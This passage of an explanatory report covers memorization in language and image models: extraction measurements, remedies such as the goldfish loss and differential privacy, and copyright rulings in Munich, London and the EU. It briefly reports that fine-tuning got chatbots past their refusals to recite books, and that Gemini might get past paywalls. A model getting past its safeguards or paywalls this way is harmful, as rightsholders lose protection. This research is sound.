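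This arithmetic shows how much a model could store, not how much a given model has stored. Cooper and colleagues found the whole *Harry Potter* book in a 70-billion-weight model, but the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 memorized much less of the books they compared. Applying the figure of 3.6 bits here is also an extrapolation, because the model in the example has 400 times as many weights as the largest model in the random-string experiment.

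A repeat of the experiment used ordinary web text with all duplicates removed. Models trained on enough of this text completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen, so a typical page that occurs only once is probably hard to recover. But real training data contains many copies and quotations of a famous novel, and repetition is one of the main causes of memorization.

### Images

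Researchers usually test an image generator for memorization by prompting it with a training picture's caption and measuring how close the output is to the original. Carlini's team found its 109 near-copies from Stable Diffusion this way in 2023, using captions of images that appeared many times in the training data. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a second experiment from the same study. The team trained 16 small image models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures. The models generated about a million images without a prompt, and the team recovered 1,280 of the original pictures, about 2.6% of the collection. The second experiment only worked because the team had the whole training set to compare against, which an outsider testing a commercial generator usually lacks.

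Later work has found further examples, but no reliable overall rate. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) used 74 images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 appears to have memorized and 10 that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorized. These are images that earlier researchers happened to find, so the counts don't show how many images either model memorized in total.

It is also unclear whether newer image generators memorize less. *MMDT* (2025), a broad set of safety tests, found more memorization in later versions of Stable Diffusion than in earlier ones, and version 2 memorized the most of all the image models tested. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) gives an example of the opposite. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could rebuild a particular template, a layout shared by many shop photographs, and version 3.5 no longer fully did so. But the newer output still had recognizable elements,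 such as a person in the same pose, and the researchers could trace it back to the source image.

Image models tend to reproduce what a picture shows more than its exact pixels, according to *MMDT*. Nearly all the models it tested could produce a recognizable version of the famous painting of the Declaration of Independence, and six open-source models reproduced the Getty Images watermark. The watermark is strong evidence that the training data included Getty pictures, but it doesn't show that anyone can recover a particular one, because the same mark appears on a huge number of them.

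### What the tests miss

A failed extraction shows only that one method failed. With 50-token prompts, Cooper and colleagues measured about 12.5% coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B. Coverage rose to nearly 80% when they used 800-token prompts, though parts of several other books could not be extracted at any prompt length they tried. GPT-4.1's low figure of 4.0% for *Harry Potter* also reflects the method, since the system refused to continue after the first chapter and a more intensive test recovered more.

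A refusal to recite a book is even weaker evidence that the book is absent from the model. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that chatbots that had refused to recite long passages reproduced up to 85–90% of some books after some further training. That figure includes matches as short as five words. When the further training used a different author's books, only 5.6% of the matching text was in runs of more than 50 words. Some titles still had high figures on this stricter count, and GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

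Short matches are weak evidence of memorization because a good language model can often guess the next few words. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 32B with Wikipedia passages and checked only the next 10 tokens. The model got them exactly right for 7.5% of passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of passages written after its training. About a quarter of the matches on training data can therefore be explained without memorization. At 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

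*How much do language models memorize?* argues that output alone doesn't prove memorization, since a model can add two numbers correctly without ever having seen that sum. This objection is right about short or predictable output. It is weak for long, distinctive prose, because models don't reproduce comparable passages from books they haven't seen.

Showing that a model memorized words from a book does not prove that the developer used the book. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues extracted four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. The passages were famous quotations that Coates had included, among them verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. The model had almost certainly memorized them from other sources.

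The prompt can also supply the answer even when the user hasn't asked the model to repeat a text. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) reports that models recovered personal details almost only when the prompt contained strong clues to them, which matters for the privacy dispute.

Matched comparisons guard against most of these errors, but a good match isn't always available. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a researcher who tests a model on the existing ones has to use other detective fiction as the baseline. The result is convincing only to the extent that this fiction resembles Doyle's stories.

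## Can a model generalize without memorizing?

Several of these disputes would shrink if developers could train models that learn from a text without memorizing any of it. In the Munich ruling, the court found a copy in the model because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, an article on the ruling, explains that on the same reasoning, a model that verifiably could not reproduce them would not contain a copy.

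The experiments suggest that developers can prevent most long verbatim copying with a modest loss in model quality. A model that memorized nothing would be considerably worse, mainly because it would have learned fewer facts.

### Fitting random labels

Statisticians long warned that a model that fits its training data too closely will do badly on new data, a problem called overfitting. Developers guarded against it with regularization, techniques that push training toward simpler models. But modern image classifiers, which assign labels such as "bus" to photographs, typically label 95–100% of their training images correctly, even when they get only 50–80% of new images right. Large datasets include some mislabelled and bizarre pictures, so a near-perfect training score implies that the classifier memorized some labels.

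In 2017 a team led by Chiyuan Zhang trained neural networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after giving the pictures random labels, so that a dog might be labelled "teapot". A network can get such labels right only by memorizing them, because no pattern connects them to the pictures. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) reports that the networks still reproduced the random labels for over 90% of the training images. The same training methods produce useful classifiers when the labels are real, so a network's ability to memorize doesn't stop it from generalizing, but the experiment doesn't show whether memorizing ever helps.

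### The cost of ignoring rare examples

Feldman argued that memorizing helps a model generalize when many kinds of example appear only once or twice. He counts a label as memorized if the model gets it right after training on that example but probably wouldn't have otherwise. The counterfactual score for documents uses the same comparison, subtracting how well a model does without training on a document from how well it does after training on it.

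Suppose a learner trains on 1,000 bird photographs, and 100 of them are the only picture of their species. Fifty of those species are merely uncommon, and each accounts for one in 1,000 of all the photographs the learner will ever meet. The other fifty are so rare that each accounts for one in 100,000. Assume that one labelled photograph is enough to recognize a species later, and that without it the learner guesses wrong. The two groups then make up these shares of future photographs:

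Uncommon species: 50 × 1/1,000 = 5%

Very rare species: 50 × 1/100,000 = 0.05%

A learner that ignores every label it has seen only once will misname about 5% of future photographs that it could have got right. Almost all of that loss comes from the uncommon species, but the learner can't pick those out to memorize, because each species in both groups has exactly one photograph in the training data. It has to memorize all 100 to avoid the loss.

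Feldman's theorem turns this into a general bound:

average error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong

τ₁ is the share of future cases that a one-off example represents on average. In the bird example it is 5.05% ÷ 100, or about half of 1/1,000. Feldman also calculates it for a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common category is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. With 50,000 categories and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their category, and τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000. If the learner guesses among ten equally common labels, it gets nine-tenths of those examples wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to a minimum error of roughly 15%.

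The theorem is about labels, which are short. A chatbot that can say when an obscure chemist was born may have had to memorize the date from a single web page, but the argument doesn't imply that it must be able to recite the page. Developers can therefore cite the theorem against a demand that models memorize no isolated facts, but it does little to justify models that output whole chapters. The result is more worrying for privacy, because facts that appear only once are often about private people.

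It is also unclear how far the theorem applies outside its own assumptions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the field, accepts the theory but notes that it is uncertain how far it extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory and argues that memorizing rare items also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

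### What raises memorization

Verbatim copying of long passages has a different main cause, repetition. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained three models from scratch on 83 billion tokens, of which 2% came from old books that stood in for copyrighted ones. They repeated some excerpts a fixed number of times, from 1 to 128, with 500 different excerpts for each number of repetitions. They prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of an excerpt. The table gives the longest continuation that matched the book exactly.

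| Times the excerpt appeared | 1 billion weights | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens |
| 16 | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens | 7,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |

The table also shows the effect of model size. At 128 repetitions, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) of 248 excerpts, while the smallest reproduced 7,000 tokens of only one.

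Longer training also increases memorization if the model sees the same text more times. Models tend to retain text seen late in training better than text seen early. Batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates to its weights, makes a smaller difference. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the smallest batches reduced copying of heavily repeated excerpts by up to about 90 tokens in every 500.

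Repeating a document a few times in training seems to have very little effect on memorization. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia, an open model whose training data repeated some high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia, up to three times. The dataset's creators had randomly set aside some documents from every source, so Wei and colleagues could compare documents Pythia was trained on with similar ones it wasn't. Pythia predicted both groups about equally well. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that no model copied more than 50 tokens of an excerpt that appeared fewer than eight times.

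Predictable text is also easier to memorize. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that models output predictable sequences verbatim far more often than surprising ones, except when the text was duplicated so heavily that predictability stopped mattering. Some of that effect probably comes from models correctly guessing text they haven't memorized, which could be subtracted by comparing the results with those for similar text the models weren't trained on.

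Models recall a passage best when it came at the very start of a stretch of text they processed in training. When Xu and colleagues put 4,000 tokens of unrelated text in front of repeated excerpts, the 8-billion-weight model's continuations resembled the originals no more than unrelated text would, even after 128 repetitions. Its general abilities did not suffer. But the model had still learned a lot about the excerpts. Its uncertainty about each next token was equivalent to a choice among 82 plausible tokens after it had seen an excerpt once, and among fewer than four after 128 repetitions. A test of only the generated text would miss this, which matters if a court asks what the weights contain.

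### Does memorization come first?

*How much do language models memorize?*, the study that estimated capacity at 3.6 bits per weight, also trained models on increasing amounts of ordinary text. Models memorized details of individual documents while the text fit within their capacity. Once the text exceeded that capacity, they memorized individual documents less and began to rely on general patterns. Commercial models should be well past this point for the average page, since their training text far exceeds their capacity.

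A model can generalize before it runs out of room to memorize. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small models on division with numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. They measured how long each model took to learn the rule and how long a model of the same size took to memorize an equal amount of random answers. Small models learned the rule first and generalized at once, even when they had plenty of room to memorize the answers. Larger models memorize faster, so they got the training answers right first and learned the rule later.

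The order therefore seems to depend on which kind of learning is faster. Division is a favourable case because one rule covers every example. No rule gives a person's date of birth, so Feldman's argument still applies to facts like that.

### Removing repeated text

If repetition causes copying, the obvious remedy is deduplication, or removing repeated copies from the training data. Xu and colleagues cite two studies from 2022. Katherine Lee's team found that deduplication substantially reduces memorization while preserving performance, and Nikhil Kandpal's team found that it makes extraction attacks less successful.

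Copies are hard to find. A news agency's story may appear on hundreds of websites with different headlines, advertisements and footers, and software that looks for identical pages will miss most of them. Developers also repeat material on purpose so that a model learns more from good sources. Pythia's training data, for example, repeated Wikipedia, and the *New York Times* alleges that Microsoft did the same with *Times* articles. The Pythia result suggests that doubling or tripling an article would barely change how much of it the model memorized, though this may not hold for models trained differently.

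### Skipping tokens

Another remedy changes what the model learns from each copy. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed the goldfish loss. A loss is the score that training tries to reduce, and in a language model it measures how badly the model predicted each next token. The goldfish loss leaves out a fraction of the tokens, for example one in four. The model still reads those tokens as context, but training never pushes it to predict them. If it later starts to recite the passage, it has to guess each omitted token, and after one wrong guess its output usually diverges from the original.

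Small chances of error on each token compound over a long passage. Hans and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each memorized token with 99.9% probability, so it recites 256 tokens perfectly in 77% of attempts. If training skips every third token and the model guesses the skipped tokens correctly 95% of the time, the figure falls to about 1%. For 16 tokens, it falls only from 98% to 75%, so the model can still often reproduce short phrases.

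The method has to skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, because otherwise the model could learn from one copy what was skipped in another. So the software uses a fixed calculation on the tokens just before each token, 13 of them in the main experiments, to determine whether to skip it. A much shorter window would damage the model's ordinary knowledge. With seven tokens, for example, the model might never learn to finish "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power".

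Hans and colleagues tested the method by training a 7-billion-weight model for 100 passes on just 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of them word for word with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss, which skipped one token in four. In a more realistic test, they mixed 2,000 articles, each repeated 50 times, into 20 billion tokens of training text. Models trained with the goldfish loss continued those articles much like a model that had never seen them.

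Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. The main drawback is that the model learns nothing directly from skipped tokens, so it needs about a third more text (26.7 billion tokens instead of 20 billion) to learn as much.

Membership tests often still work on goldfish models. Hans and colleagues ran two such tests, set so strictly that they wrongly flagged only one unseen article in 1,000. The simpler test caught fewer than 10% of the training articles, down from over 95% in an ordinary model, but the sharper one still caught more than 60%. An attacker who searches through many possible continuations can also recover more text, especially if training skips few tokens. Hans and colleagues offer no guarantee, and their results suggest that a goldfish model is very unlikely to recite a book but still holds a good deal of information about it.

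Developers have since used the method on large models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied it to models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, skipping half the tokens, and memorization fell to about the level of text the models had not trained on. Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, used the goldfish loss throughout its main training but skipped only one token in 50. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers chose this rate because it suppressed verbatim copying in their trials without hurting performance. At that rate, about 36% of 50-token stretches contain no skipped token (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), but almost every 500-token stretch contains at least one. The setting should therefore stop a model from reciting chapters, but it protects short poems and lyrics less well.

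It's hard to tell from Apertus how much the goldfish loss reduces a model's factual knowledge. The 70-billion-weight version scores 58.9 on a group of factual tests, against 66.7 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, though the two are level on general language understanding. But the 8-billion version scores higher than Meta's model of the same size on the factual tests, 56.9 to 53.2. Apertus's developers also left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling, so the goldfish loss is only one of many differences between the Apertus and Llama models.

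### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single training item can change the finished model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, and D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one item. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would output a particular phone number. The formula limits how much more likely including the item can make such a result, and ε (epsilon) sets that limit. If ε and δ are both 0, the item makes no difference. At ε = 2, it can make a result at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, plus the tiny extra probability δ. A lower ε gives a stronger guarantee. The guarantee also covers anything people later do with the model,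 so no prompt can get around it.

Developers usually achieve this by changing each training step. The software calculates how each item would change the weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise. The noise mostly hides details that come from a single item, but patterns that many items share remain.

Google did this throughout the training of VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, about 800 words. If the model had a one-in-a-billion chance of outputting a secret it had never seen, including that secret in one training sequence could raise the chance to at most about 7.5 in a billion. Google prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some.

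The loss of quality was large. These are the percentages of correct answers on four benchmarks, compared with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
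| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

The biggest drop is on trivia, as Feldman's argument would predict, because many trivia answers appear in only a few documents. Feldman had already pointed to the same pattern in image classifiers. In a 2017 experiment, private training cut accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. Feldman's theory also implies that groups of people who are rare in the training data lose the most accuracy.

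Later work found that private models also make more things up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had VaultGemma write Wikipedia articles and used software to check each claim. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2, which predates those articles, scored 39.1%. A weaker memory might have been tolerable if VaultGemma had left out what it did not know, but it made false statements instead. Ramesh and colleagues had expected privacy to conflict with factual knowledge, partly because of 2025 work by Merullo and others on memorization and recall.

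GPT-2 trained with differential privacy on invented facts learned none of them at ε of 13 or below, even those it saw 900 times. But that experiment was tiny, and VaultGemma did learn some facts at ε = 2. Its training used batches of about half a million sequences, which dilutes the noise added for privacy, and few developers can afford that.

Applying differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, takes less computation. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this for an assistant that learns from private code. The VaultGemma team warns that this approach gives a false sense of security, since the original training data stays unprotected. Private fine-tuning also limits what the model learns. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new articles about AI, ordinary fine-tuning raised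 its share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning at ε = 16 raised it only to 33.8%.

Differential privacy also gives weak protection to widely copied text, which is where copyright holders need it most. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time, and its training data could include the same document up to seven times. For seven copies, the general bound allows an output to be e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as likely as it would be without them, which guarantees almost nothing. A lyric on thousands of websites therefore gets no useful protection from the formula, even though Google's tests found no copying in practice. Deduplication and the goldfish loss work better for such a lyric, while differential privacy suits information like a home address that appears on a single page.

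### Judging developers by their training decisions

Since developers have these options, a court could ask whether they used them. Wei and colleagues propose a legal standard of "fair learning", which they define as "a training regime that does not substantially increase the memorization of copyrighted data". Under this standard, a model could memorize some data, and a court would ask which of the developer's choices increased memorization and by how much.

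In a case, the rightsholder would first have to show that they own the work and that the developer copied it for training. The developer would then have to show that its training decisions did not contribute substantially to memorization. Wei and colleagues put this burden on the developer because only the developer has the data, the records and usually the expertise. If the developer produced a credible analysis, the rightsholder would have to identify a specific unfair decision or a gap in the evidence. Finally, the court would decide whether the model memorized too much.

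The Pythia study shows what such evidence could look like. Its comparison of seen and unseen documents would help the developer answer the charge that it had repeated Wikipedia too often. Wei and colleagues recommend that developers set aside a random part of their data before training so that anyone can run this comparison later. They also estimated how Pythia would have changed without each of its 22 data sources, by counting how much similar text the other sources contained. By this estimate, removing the court opinions or medical papers would have made the biggest difference. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the comparison, because they rely on a correlation across only 22 points. Retraining the model without a source would settle the question, and Meta ran experiments of that kind to defend its choice of data in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

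The proposal fits the evidence better than requiring models never to memorize, since it would let a model memorize isolated facts while penalizing a developer who ignored a cheap remedy. But it leaves each court to make the hardest decision, how much memorization is too much. Wei and colleagues' measures also can't distinguish an author's original expression from facts and stock phrases, so they overstate the amount of memorization relevant to copyright.

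Model size is an awkward case for the standard. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, going from one billion to eight billion weights greatly increased copying, so choosing the larger model literally fits the definition of a training decision that substantially increases memorization. Yet developers build bigger models because they work better, and few courts would call that unfair. The standard would need a way to weigh a choice's benefits against the copying it causes, which Wei and colleagues leave to the threshold each court sets.

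## Is a trained model a copy of the works it was trained on?

If a model's weights count as a copy of a song, the developer may infringe copyright just by making the model, even if no user ever asks for the song. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that courts and litigants paid little attention to this possibility until November 2025. Some early US plaintiffs had claimed more broadly that a model is a derivative work (an adaptation, like the film of a novel) of everything in its training data, which would include works of which the model retains almost nothing. Judges generally rejected that claim.

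Two European courts then ruled on the narrower question a week apart. On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store photographs from the picture agency Getty Images. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models contain the lyrics of nine German songs. The two claimants argued different things and brought different evidence, though commentators often present the rulings as opposites.

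### Nine lyrics in Munich

Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that GEMA built its case by testing GPT-4 and custom chatbots based on GPT-4o, which returned its members' lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes. Besides "Atemlos", the nine songs included Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and Rolf Zuckowski's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". GEMA did not have to show what OpenAI had trained on. The court compared the original lyrics with the models' answers to simple prompts and concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics.

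German law takes its right of reproduction from an EU directive that covers direct and indirect copies, temporary and permanent ones, in any form. Applying that right, the court held that the lyrics were physically fixed in the models because the models could reproduce them. It also held that the lyrics were perceptible, at least indirectly, because a user could call them up through the chat interface. Reading the lyrics from the model's weights requires a machine, as does watching a film stored on a disc.

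OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words, so its answers vary. The court rejected this objection, which is also technically weak because a model produces a whole chorus only if its weights make each word likely.

OpenAI also relied on the text and data mining exception. The court held that the exception covers the copies a developer must make to collect pages and convert them into machine-readable text. The exception does not cover copies made in the next phase, when the model trains on that text, because those copies do not prepare for any mining. The court refused to broaden the exception to help innovation because it considered the wording clear. It also rejected the argument that songwriters had implicitly consented, because they had no reason to expect this use of their work.

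The answers also infringed copyright, and the court held OpenAI responsible for them. A user who "provoked" an infringing output might be responsible instead, but someone who simply asks for a chorus is not. The ruling also treated the output as a communication to the public, a separate right under EU law, according to Okoń in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and in its outputs, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI also had to disclose how far it had reproduced the lyrics and what it had earned from them, and to pay damages. GEMA lost only its claim that ChatGPT had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The first-instance judgment was not yet final when Meese described it, and Meese thought an appeal very likely.

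### Is a model like an MP3?

On 31 July 2026, GEMA won a second case before the same judges, about musical compositions and the song generator Suno. The court compared the way Suno's model holds songs to lossy formats such as JPEG and MP3.

A lossy format makes a file smaller by discarding part of the original. JPEG software divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones, which the eye barely notices. MP3 software drops sounds that louder sounds would drown out. Nobody can recover the exact recording from an MP3, yet people accept that an MP3 of a song is a copy of it. The comparison with lossy formats therefore answers the argument that a model cannot contain a song because its version is inexact, or because the file is unrecognizable until a program decodes it.

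Some litigants compare the whole model to a compressed file, and the comparison works much less well there. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US case brought by authors, the plaintiffs' lawyers relied on an expert who likened training to compressing a giant file into a ZIP file that loses some of its contents, although ZIP compression loses nothing. Sag replies in *The Fallacy of Compression* that the analogy is technically accurate but thoroughly misleading. An MP3 encoder removes the same kinds of information from every song by fixed rules, whereas a model memorizes unevenly, and nobody can say in advance which works it will retain word for word. Proof that a model has memorized one work is therefore weak evidence that it has memorized another.

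A model is too small to store everything it was trained on the way an MP3 stores a song, which supports Sag. A typical MP3, at 128 kilobits per second, takes up about one-eleventh of the space of the same music on a CD. The Llama model with 8 billion weights could hold at most about one two-thousandth of its training text, even after a very good program had compressed that text.

But Sag's argument does little to weaken GEMA's case, because GEMA claimed only that OpenAI's models contain nine lyrics, and it tested for those nine. For a work that a model has memorized heavily, like the first Harry Potter book in Llama 3.1 70B, the comparison with an MP3 is quite good. If anything, it understates how accurate the model's copy is, since that copy differed from the book mostly in formatting.

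Sag accepts the word "compression" in its technical sense, and that sense is useful because it gives a way to measure how much of a passage a model supplies. Suppose two people have the same model, and one wants to send the other a passage in as few bits as possible. The recipient's model already predicts each next token, so the sender only needs to supply what the prediction lacks. The cost for a token, or for a whole passage, to which the model gives probability p is:

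bits still needed = −log₂ p

A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit to encode, and one with a probability of 99% takes about a hundredth of a bit. The table applies this to passages of 50 tokens, again assuming that ordinary text takes 4 bits per token.

| 50-token passage | Probability the model gives it | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text the model has not seen | about 10⁻⁶⁰ | 200 |
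| Memorized by the matched-comparison test, but out of any user's reach | 10⁻²⁷ | 90 |
| Just passes the usual extraction threshold | 0.1% | 10 |
| Every token has a probability of 99% | 61% | 0.7 |

For a passage that just passes the extraction threshold, the weights supply about 190 of the 200 bits, so it seems natural to say that the passage is in the model. The passage with probability 10⁻²⁷ is much harder to classify, because the weights supply more than half of the information, yet no realistic number of prompts would produce the passage.

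### What Getty did not argue

Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, explains that Getty originally accused Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, of scraping millions of its pictures for training. Before the trial ended, Getty dropped its claims of direct copyright infringement and of infringing its database rights. It had trouble proving that Stability AI had trained the model in Britain and that the weights had copied or stored its photographs.

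Getty kept a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in infringing copies that someone else has made. Getty had to show that Stability AI had imported the model into the UK or dealt in it there, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability AI knew or had reason to believe it was an infringing copy.

Getty relied on a provision of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act under which an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Because training involves copying pictures, Getty argued that a model trained abroad was an infringing copy whatever its weights contained. It did not argue that the weights contained its photographs.

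Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" can be intangible, so software delivered over the internet can qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy, even a temporary one. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights never contained one, because they are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

Many people now quote that sentence as a finding about how AI models work, but it is weak evidence for any general claim because nobody at the trial was trying to prove the opposite. Carlini's team had extracted 109 near-copies of training images from an earlier version of Stable Diffusion, but none were of Getty's images, so Getty might have struggled to prove the opposite if it had tried.

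Getty did have evidence about its watermark, and the judge found that Stability AI had infringed Getty's trade marks in a limited number of images that displayed the Getty or iStock marks. According to Haviv and colleagues, Getty's team got these marks with prompts that copied the exact grammar and structure of real Getty captions. Such prompts are far more leading than a request for a chorus.

The two courts disagreed less on the law than the outcomes suggest. Both asked whether the model contained a copy, but GEMA produced nine texts that could hardly have come from anywhere else, while Getty offered no photograph. The courts did differ on how to describe what the weights hold. The Munich judges treated learned probabilities as a possible form of copy, while the sentence from London, taken literally, implies that learned patterns never are. Under the London judge's test, a photograph that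 anyone could extract from Stable Diffusion would have raised a harder question.

Getty appealed on the meaning of "infringing copy", and the Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026. A win for Getty would go further than the Munich ruling. Any model whose training would have infringed UK copyright could then be an infringing copy when someone imports it, whether or not it has memorized any works.

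### The EU's highest court and the press

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union began when Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, sued Google over its chatbot Gemini, which had summarized one of the publisher's articles. Like Company said that Google had systematically reproduced its content in training and that Gemini's answers replaced visits to its site. Google denied that Gemini stores such content, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright*. A Budapest court referred four questions to the EU court, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

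Few expected the court to settle the status of models. Verfassungsblog (2025) predicted that the judges would avoid what it called a "tricky question". The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, urged caution because the facts in the referral were unclear.

In an opinion published on 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General (an adviser who proposes a ruling to the judges), advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is the only thing the press publishers' right covers.

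The Advocate General discussed training anyway, in case the judges disagreed. Szpunar (2026), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, takes the position that training involves acts of reproduction, and deals with "the trained model in itself" separately from the training process. He warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases, so this part of the opinion is not settled EU law on whether weights are copies.

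He is more definite about the text and data mining exception. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports his view that it normally covers training AI models, under two conditions. Developers must have lawful access to the works, so they may not use obvious pirate sites or get around technical protections. They must also respect rightsholders' machine-readable opt-outs. An instruction to crawlers in a website's robots.txt file is enough, and a clause in the site's terms of use might be too, if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

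This conflicts with the Munich ruling, which confined the exception to preparing the data. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar, the reasoning in *GEMA v OpenAI* will need revision, but GEMA might still win. It had declared a general opt-out on behalf of its members, and the lyrics were not available online with the rightsholders' consent, so both of Szpunar's limits could apply. The exception also limits how long copies may be kept, so a court could accept that training is lawful mining and still ask why the developer needs to keep the song afterwards.

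Most of the opinion is about how Gemini fetches web pages while it answers. Szpunar thinks this can infringe the publishers' right if Gemini gets past a paywall or a block on scraping, or if its answer follows an article's wording so closely that nobody needs to read the original. Facts remain free for anyone to report. In these cases the wording comes from a page Gemini has just retrieved, so it could infringe without having memorized any articles, and the court can decide the case without ruling on the model's weights.

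Szpunar also warned against drawing overly broad conclusions from the opinion, as Eleonora Rosati, a law professor whose work the opinion cites, notes in Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026). The opinion does not bind the court, which had set no date for judgment when Cornelißen wrote. Even so, some lawyers had worried about Szpunar's interest in the subject since the hearing. In TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz called one line of Szpunar's questions particularly problematic and warned against treating patterns in weights as copies. Guadamuz also co-wrote a Google-funded study of the case with Bonadio, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026).

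The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024, and the case continued in 2026. The court asked whether OpenAI infringes ANI's copyright by storing its news to train ChatGPT, and whether it does so by using the news to answer users. It also asked whether India's fair dealing exceptions apply, and whether an Indian court has jurisdiction when OpenAI's servers are in the United States. The storage question is closest to the Munich ruling, but it refers to data kept for training, so a judge could answer it by looking only at OpenAI's datasets.

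A news agency also has a weaker claim than a songwriter that a model contains a copy of its work. Under US law, as Haviv and colleagues note, articles that mainly convey facts get only "thin" protection, against verbatim or near-verbatim copying. A model may have learned every fact in a report and still contain nothing that copyright protects.

### How easy must it be to get the work out?

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a trained model is a copy of any work it has memorized, and that the developer makes that copy during training, whether or not a user later asks for the work. Their argument depends on the breadth of the US copyright statute, which covers any method of reproducing a work, including methods nobody has developed yet.

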